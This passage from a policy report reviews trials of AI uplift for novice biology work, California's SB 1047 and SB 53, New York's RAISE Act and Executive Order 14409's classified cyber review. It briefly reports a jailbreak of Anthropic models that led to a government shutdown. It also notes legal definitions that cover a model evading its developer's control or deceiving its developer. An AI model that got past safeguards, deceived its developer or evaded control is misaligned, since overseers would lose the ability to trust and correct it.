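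The comparison with experts somewhat favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A few of the novices had also evaluated language models before. The advantage over novices without models is better evidence of uplift, although only ten people produced most of the results on written questions and everyone knew whether they had a model. Models gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of tasks. The researchers think this was because both groups had been given the scientific paper they needed, which suggests that much of a model's contribution is finding the right source.

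Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. In molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices sometimes rejected good answers or asked poor questions. About 90% of them gave no sign that safeguards made it difficult to get the models to discuss sensitive biology, though the models dated from before or around the time Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 filters.

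### The same models in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested hands-on laboratory work in the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the filters that block dangerous biology content.

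Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that used harmless materials but resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them, and the researchers registered their main question before the trial began.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
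|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the core sequence could easily have been due to chance. Growing cells was the only task with fairly good evidence that models helped, and people with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner. They tended to get further on the other tasks too. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models reached the step than people without them.

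Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that a language model would raise a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a modest hindrance, nothing at all or more than a doubling, though the model gave an 85.5% chance that it was positive. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32, from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, those figures would give:

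| Estimate | Calculation | Chance of completing the core sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 6.6% × 0.69 | 4.6% |
| Best estimate | 6.6% × 1.32 | 8.7% |
| High end | 6.6% × 2.35 | 15.5% |

At the high end, more than one in seven novices would finish with a model, compared with one in fifteen without one. The trial does not rule out uplift of that size.

The trial was much less able to detect an effect than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, an 80% chance would have required a little over 300 people in each group, about four times the actual number.

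### Why written and practical results differ

The two experiments of 2026 used models of the same generation, including several of the same models, so a difference in the technology cannot explain their different results. The tasks also differed. In a written question, an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not realise that anything has gone wrong, in which case they cannot ask about it.

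Beginners also have trouble recognising bad advice. In the written study, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, because the models usually performed better than they did. But trusting the models hurt participants in the laboratory, where the models frequently proposed wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct no more often.

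Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Four in ten participants in the group with models never uploaded a picture for advice. By the last week, people who used the models found them less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without them had become more convinced that a model would have helped.

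Practice with the models might explain part of the gap, but people who used them more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Scoring also matters, because a novice who answers 28% of test questions correctly gets credit for each one, but a novice who completes two of the three core laboratory tasks counts as a failure. As in the first section's table, weak performance on one requirement can cancel a large gain on another.

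Tacit knowledge explains less than many people expected. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Far more people failed at assembling DNA and producing the virus. Assembling DNA involves a good deal of planning and checking that can be done on a computer, so hands-on skill was not the only barrier to that step.

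### The sceptics and the problem of old models

Sceptics of biological uplift can point out that the best-designed test of the claim found no significant effect, and neither did the earlier planning trials. Specialists had also overestimated the danger. Before the later trial, experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the people with models to complete the core sequence, against 12% of those without. This error matters beyond one experiment because companies rely partly on specialists' judgement for their thresholds. Sceptics can add that the trial was easier than an attack would be, since it supplied a laboratory and materials and did not require anyone to join the steps into a complete project. This supports Olvera's view that planning a weapon is much easier than building one.

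The main reply is that trials lag behind models. Nearly eight months passed between the first laboratory session and publication in February 2026. Participants gained access to two newer models during the trial, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst risk from the most advanced models, and note that newer biological assistants make fewer errors with sequences.

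Rising test scores are not enough to support that reply, because high scores had already failed to predict the laboratory result. The reply is most convincing about the mistakes that held people back. Wrong DNA sequences were an important obstacle in the trial, and later models are considerably better at working with sequences. Better advice might have helped more people complete that task, though it would not have improved their manual skill. The argument is weaker for producing the virus, where the people with models did slightly worse at reaching the intermediate milestone.

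There will always be a newer model than the one in the last trial, so if that is enough to dismiss every negative result, the claim of uplift can never be disproved. Repeating the experiment with newer models would address this, but by October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. A new trial could use progress through the steps as its main measure, since too few participants completed all the steps in the last trial to measure completion well. It could also include people with some laboratory training, whom OpenAI's specialists had expected to benefit most.

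## The state laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier AI companies based on the compute they use and the revenue they earn. Coverage does not depend on whether a model has passed a biological threshold, which companies have found hard to establish. Covered companies must assess and report on risks that include biological weapons. California's legislators adopted this approach after the governor vetoed an earlier bill partly because he thought a model's size was a poor guide to its danger.

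### SB 1047 and the veto

Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have covered any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Biden's executive order used the same compute figure. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

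The dollar figures would have risen with inflation, although computing tends to get cheaper. Suppose that 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million, so that 10¹⁸ operations cost one dollar. If the price then fell by half, training a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would cost

(1.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸) × $0.50 = $75 million

and the model would be outside the bill. The cost threshold would have spared small developers, but it would also have let larger and larger models escape. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested moving the compute threshold the other way, downwards, as algorithms improved. From 2027 a state agency could have changed SB 1047's compute thresholds by regulation, but not its cost thresholds.

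The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". The first on its list was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties", a phrase the bill did not define. The list also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered any other harm of comparable gravity.

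Before training began, developers would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 they would have needed an independent audit every year. If a model caused death, injury or certain other harms, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of its training compute, or 30% for a repeat offence, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill.

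Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system.

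Evidence from biology supports the first objection. The versions of Evo that researchers used to design working phages took about 10²³ operations or fewer to train, at most a thousandth of the bill's threshold. The second objection applies better to hiring software than to weapons. Rules based on the setting would miss someone who asks a chatbot about pathogens at home, because no regulator would class the home as a high-risk setting.

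Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that if Congress did not act, a state might have to do so alone. He then asked three experts to recommend an approach: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment.

### Four kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a working group published in June 2025, sorts thresholds by what they measure. It also compares them by how early a developer can know the result, how easy the result is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

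| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer can know | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small companies with influential models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Predicts risk poorly |
| The model itself | Results on tests of a dangerous capability | After development | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
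| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not have the figures |

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start from the purpose of the law. A law meant to protect start-ups could exempt companies by head count or revenue, while one meant to prevent the misuse of dual-use capabilities could classify models by their test results. On that principle, a law about biological weapons should use a capability threshold. But they also recognise that this is difficult in practice, because nobody has settled which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough.

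They recommend against using training compute alone. If legislators do use it, it may work best as an inexpensive first filter to identify companies that deserve a closer look. They are more sceptical of tests based on overall company size, which they call "generally undesirable". Such tests can miss a company like China's DeepSeek and include a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Whatever measure legislators choose, they should be able to replace it later as well as adjust the threshold.

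### Who falls under SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the class in four steps:

1. A *foundation model* is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
2. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.
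3. A *frontier developer* has trained such a model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute for it.
4. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The first step excludes most specialised biological models, whatever their size. SB 1047 had no such limit, so the law that Newsom signed is narrower on the point he had raised in his veto. This made little difference, since no well-known biological model had come near 10²⁶ operations. The two bills differ much more in the burden they place on companies. Covering the wrong companies would have been a serious mistake under SB 1047, which could have stopped them from releasing a model, but it matters less under the signed law, which mainly requires them to publish documents.

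In the second step, developers must add up the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has used

8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and has made a frontier model, although neither stage passed the threshold by itself. This partly closes the gap that Anderljung and colleagues had noticed, in which a developer starts from a model just below the line and continues training it.

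The law may still leave a gap when two companies are involved. Suppose that one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another downloads it and adds 2 × 10²⁵. The total exceeds 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used", and neither company has used 10²⁶. A court could conclude that the model has no frontier developer. Someone who downloaded a frontier model and retrained it on dangerous biological data with little compute would probably not be a frontier developer either. Business groups had asked the legislature to state that a developer is not responsible for models that others have substantially modified, but the law does not settle the matter.

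### Catastrophic risk

SB 53 replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

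- giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers help to a trained scientist as well as to a beginner, because "expert-level" describes the help, not the person who receives it. But the help must concern a weapon. If honest researchers used a model to modify a virus and the virus escaped from their laboratory, this part of the definition would not apply, whereas the EU's Code of Practice includes accidents.

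The law also excludes risks from information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This is a version of marginal risk, with a baseline that leaves out other foundation models. In the earlier example, a new model raised a novice's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points compared with the internet, but by only 0.1 compared with an older downloadable model. If all the gain came from information, the full 0.4 points would count under SB 53, because the older model is also a foundation model. SB 1047 had excluded information available from anything except a covered model, so an older model below its thresholds would have been part of the baseline and only 0.1 points would have counted. SB 53 is stricter here because developers cannot excuse a series of small increases by comparing each new model only with the one before it.

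Legislators had only thin evidence about biology. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still relied mainly on the MIT classroom exercise of 2023, which had no control group. The committee wrote that models could "at least in theory" enable untrained people to make biological weapons. Elsewhere in the same analysis, it wrote without that qualification that a frontier model could guide a user in making a previously unknown pathogen. The exercise involved no laboratory work and had not shown this. For chemical weapons, the committee cited a modified drug-discovery program, a narrow tool that SB 53 does not cover.

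### What companies must report

The duties depend on the company's tier, as four invented companies show.

| Company | Training compute | Revenue | Could the model help make a weapon? | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chatbot company | 3 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion | No | All, including reports on catastrophic risk |
| Start-up with rich investors | 2 × 10²⁶ | $40 million | Yes | Basic report on the model, and incident reports |
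| Foreign company that publishes its parameters | 5 × 10²⁵ | $3 billion | Yes | None |
| Biology laboratory | 2 × 10²⁴ | None | Yes | None |

Changing any answer in the fourth column would not change the last column. Biological danger affects only what the first company has to write.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models' parameters. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Companies must therefore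 address biological risk, which the Seoul Commitments did not require.

Under California's law, each company chooses its own threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill set no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage these risks. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less or to make vaguer promises. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul Commitments had much the same terms, which allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

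Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers. But the law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of it, if someone is killed or hurt, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the last requires no harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft of parameters that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A company whose filters stopped an attempted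 biological attack would probably not have to tell the state under SB 53. This is a serious omission, because near misses are the most useful evidence about a danger that has so far caused no known catastrophe.

### New York's amendments and Illinois's audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with much larger fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

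| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue; lighter duties below that revenue | The same compute and revenue thresholds |
| Harm | CBRN weapon causing mass casualties; other harms from $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | As in SB 53 |
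| Main duties | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework and risk summaries | Published framework, registration with the state |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

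The fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The EU's maximum is at least 3% of annual revenue. A company that broke its framework many times could pay more, but publicity and lawsuits will probably worry it more than the fine.

New York's most useful addition may be the requirement that developers register with the state, which at least lets people see who is missing from the register. California leaves companies to work out for themselves whether they have passed 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders usually cannot count them. Bommasani and colleagues warned that companies may not comply with a rule if they alone decide whether it covers them, as happened under an earlier AI policy in New York.

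Illinois went further in checking what companies say. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028. California had considered the same requirement for SB 53. According to an earlier analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, the legislature had planned to start the audits in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. It removed the requirement after companies objected to the bill.

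The Illinois audits' effectiveness will depend on what auditors are allowed to see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that published documents are not enough, because many important details are rightly confidential and companies should not assess themselves. They want auditors to have secure access to models, internal records and staff, and to disclose any financial ties to the companies. They describe four levels of assurance, of which current practice reaches at most the first. The top two are not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

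For biology, an auditor could check that a company had run the tests it promised, reported the bad results along with the good ones, and kept its filters on. That would be better than relying on the company's word. But an auditor would face the same "zone of ambiguity" as Anthropic in judging whether a model gave a novice dangerous help.

### Whom the revenue threshold misses

Because SB 53 sets its tiers by revenue, a start-up that raised billions from investors and trained a very large model before selling anything would have no duty under the law to write a framework or assess biological risk. The law uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that grew from $300 million to $3 billion during 2027 would remain in the lighter tier until 2028.

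The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made this objection themselves. They argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited the California Report's warning about DeepSeek. These groups also represent large companies, which would rather not have duties that their smaller competitors escape. The objection is sound all the same, though DeepSeek is a poor example of it. The company's published figures for its V3 model, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, give

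6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about a thirtieth of the threshold. SB 53 would have missed V3 because of its compute even if DeepSeek had earned more than Google. Removing the revenue threshold would bring in start-ups with very large models, but not efficient ones like DeepSeek.

SB 53 does not limit its definition of a developer to American companies. But if a foreign developer passed both thresholds and had no property or business in California, the state's attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from it. A fine also would not remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

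Combining the two thresholds does avoid the opposite mistake of covering large companies that build only small models. A carmaker with $100 billion in revenue that experiments with a small model is not covered, because it has not used 10²⁶ operations. This resolves half of the California Report's objection to tests of company size.

In its findings, the California Legislature states that it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but concedes that such companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require another law. The revenue threshold partly reflects a judgement that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models. Anthropic, which supported the bill, made this argument, and in 2025 few companies without large revenues could pay for 10²⁶ operations. To get the law passed, the legislature also raised the threshold from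 $100 million in an earlier version to $500 million, one of many concessions to the bill's opponents.

The compromise is reasonable for a disclosure law, since the companies above both thresholds make most of the leading American models and can afford the paperwork. It would be much harder to defend as a way to find the models most useful to someone making a biological weapon. The law's safeguard against going out of date is also weak. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, considering whether developers can know their status before training and whether outsiders can verify it. The department may suggest capability tests, but only the legislature can adopt them. The legislature had removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation.

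### The first filings

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies can comply partly with documents they already produce, because the law accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Some companies also wrote new documents, including Anthropic, which published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. That framework is a public commitment in addition to the policy Anthropic rewrote two months later.

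The first prominent complaint concerned cybersecurity. According to Fortune, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that when a law holds a company to its own promises, enforcement can depend on how clearly the company wrote them.

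California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first nine months. The public cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous, combined figures every year from January 2027. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and members of Congress have proposed bills that would do so.

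## Executive Order 14409 and the classified cyber test

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic intelligence, decide which AI models are "covered frontier models". The decision depends on a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". California and New York, by contrast, use numerical thresholds in their statutes to determine which AI companies they regulate. Under the order, developers of covered models may give the government access before release, but do not have to. The order does not mention biological weapons, although they had been among the first reasons for treating frontier AI as a risk class. Proposals before Congress still included biology, but none had become law by early December.

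### How a model becomes "covered"

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains the rules on models. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop the benchmark and a voluntary framework around it.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model.
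2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who receive the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

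The 30 days therefore run up to the release to partners, which may come well before the public gets the model.

Giving some users early access to a model makes sense as a defense against cyberattacks. If a model can find a flaw in a bank's software, the bank can use it to find and repair the flaw before attackers exploit it. Early access would do much less against a biological weapon because nobody can correct a weakness in the human immune system in 30 days, although a vaccine laboratory might benefit from a powerful model.

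The order combines a capability threshold with a national-security designation. Officials measure what a model can do, which is closer to the danger than the number of operations used to train it. But a developer cannot calculate a classified score from its training plans, as it could calculate training compute, so it has to ask officials whether its model is covered.

Trump also wrote that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company that ignores the framework does not violate the order. However, this limit applies only to section 3 and does not change the government's powers under other laws, one of which officials used later the same month.

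### A text without biology

The order does not contain the words "biological", "chemical", "nuclear" or "weapon". The closest it comes is a promise to confront "any and all threats" and a section on crime. That section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who do so to further another crime. It would cover someone who used AI to steal a laboratory's data on a pathogen, but not someone who only asked a chatbot for help with the pathogen. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not mention biology either.

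A cyber test may still select many of the models most useful in biology, though it was not designed to, because general-purpose models tend to improve at several subjects together. ChatGPT agent's main strength in biology was searching the scientific literature, and a test of hacking ability might not have selected it. A model such as Evo, which generates DNA sequences but cannot write software, would not qualify. Even when the NSA designates a model, the order does not require anyone to test it for biological risks.

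Cyber capabilities are also much easier to measure than biological ones. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a computer network built for the purpose, and they can repeat the test as often as they like without endangering anyone. The closest equivalent in biology, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, took eight weeks and still gave no clear answer. An official who wanted a usable threshold within 60 days had good reason to start with cyber capabilities and leave biology for later, but the order does not schedule a biology test.

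### From the 2024 memorandum to the cancelled draft

The NSA's role began under Biden, who signed a national security memorandum, NSM-25, in October 2024. It described frontier models as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance. It directed the AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, to seek voluntary tests of at least two such models before release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act maliciously on their own. The memorandum also called for classified tests, with the NSA responsible for cyber risks and the Department of Energy for nuclear and radiological risks. For biology and chemistry, several departments first had to draw up a plan. Executive Order 14409 thus developed the cyber part of a programme in which work on biology had moved more slowly.

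Biden's officials also tried to control the export of the models themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring licences to send the parameters of some models abroad. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except those that anyone could download. The bureau justified the rule partly by saying that advanced models could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

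Trump's policy still included biology in July 2025, when his administration published the AI Action Plan. The plan warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. It proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and having the government enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. It also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and for the government to evaluate whether the most advanced AI systems posed cyber risks or could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

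The plan chose the former AI Safety Institute to lead those evaluations. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* recounts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress has never established the centre in law, so officials can change its work as easily as they changed its name. Executive Order 14409 assigns it no role of its own and only requires the agencies developing the benchmark to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST.

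Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 probably shifted attention to cyber. The company gave the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response. His role may explain why the order puts the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws.

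A nearly identical order was ready in late May. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it after a night of lobbying. The opponents included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" that would reduce the American lead over China. The main change in the June version was to cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, although some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

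Having 30 days rather than 90 matters little for a computer test that runs in hours. It would have mattered a good deal for biology, because the laboratory part of the trial by Hong and colleagues can be repeated in 90 days but not in 30.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's newest models

In mid-June the government took two Anthropic models off the market, although the executive order gave it no power to do so. Lau and colleagues report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Bessent about a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to answer requests it should refuse. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Amodei declined, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify removing the models for everyone. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on both.

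Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes the legal instrument as an "is-informed" letter. Under American export rules, the Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product, without first writing a general regulation. Export law can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic said it could not separate out foreign users, or its own foreign employees, in real time. The export restriction therefore became a worldwide shutdown that also affected Americans.

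According to Mills, nobody had applied such controls directly to a model's parameters before. The abandoned January 2025 rule would have done so for all closed models above a published threshold. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question exports a model, since the parameters stay on the company's computers. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick to explain the legal basis. Legion LegalTech, which has developers in Canada, sued, claiming that the shutdown threatened its existence.

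White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had examined, so this condition would probably have kept every leading model off the market. A more useful test would measure how much each jailbreak lets someone do. A jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer is less serious than one that disables a model's biological filters for weeks.

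After negotiations, the department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June. Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on shared standards for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Lutnick wrote that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic did not keep its commitments. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the length of the shutdown at nineteen days.

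The government believed a model on sale was unsafe, but the developer refused to withdraw it and no American law provided for a recall. The European Commission gained that power in August. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Export law was a poor substitute for a recall power because it distinguishes users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to exclude foreigners, an American planning an attack could have kept using the model.

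The government influenced OpenAI's next release without a formal order. For the first two weeks, at the White House's request, the company gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations that officials had vetted. It had not planned any such limit. Dean Ball, who wrote most of the AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". After June, developers deciding whether to join the voluntary framework knew what could happen to a company that refused a government request.

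### The framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the framework by the beginning of August, but the White House had still not published it in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's submission of its Astra model is public knowledge only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it. He called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

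De Mooy accepts that the government should review models with advanced cyber capabilities, and objects to the way it does so. She wants any developer, customer or member of Congress to be able to find out:

- which capabilities make a model covered, and what evidence counts;
- how long a review can last and what happens when the time runs out;
- how the government chooses the organisations that get early access;
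- how a developer can challenge a decision;
- what the public will learn, and when.

De Mooy's best comparison is with older export controls. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which the rules began to apply, but kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review. She also proposes that a review end with permission to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

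The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concentrates on the NSA, whose director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the agency makes a mistake, nobody outside it has the information to notice. The federation proposes that the Defense Department have research centres that work mainly for the government, such as the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they would not depend on money from the developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

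A columnist at Semafor gave the best public defence of secrecy. He argued that there is little to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as safe, and that the framework mainly gives the government a head start in understanding new capabilities. Some of those capabilities would be useful for American cyber operations, and any government would keep them private. Test questions also become less useful once developers can train on them. If officials ever add biology to the benchmark, publishing the tasks could give attackers a list of what to work on.

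These are good reasons to classify the tests and the detailed results, but not the kinds of capability that matter, the time limits or the right of appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their thresholds for biological weapons in general terms, and nobody has shown that this helped an attacker. The secrecy also prevents people outside the government from knowing whether officials have added biology to the reviews since June, or whether any expert in the subject takes part.

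The same Semafor article cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only American developers' best products and exempt cheaper software. The reviews would then miss older or foreign models that anyone can download, including those good enough at biology to concern regulators. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, so the public lost one source of evidence as the secret reviews began.

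On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to use internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

### DualChem, a chemistry test from the renamed centre

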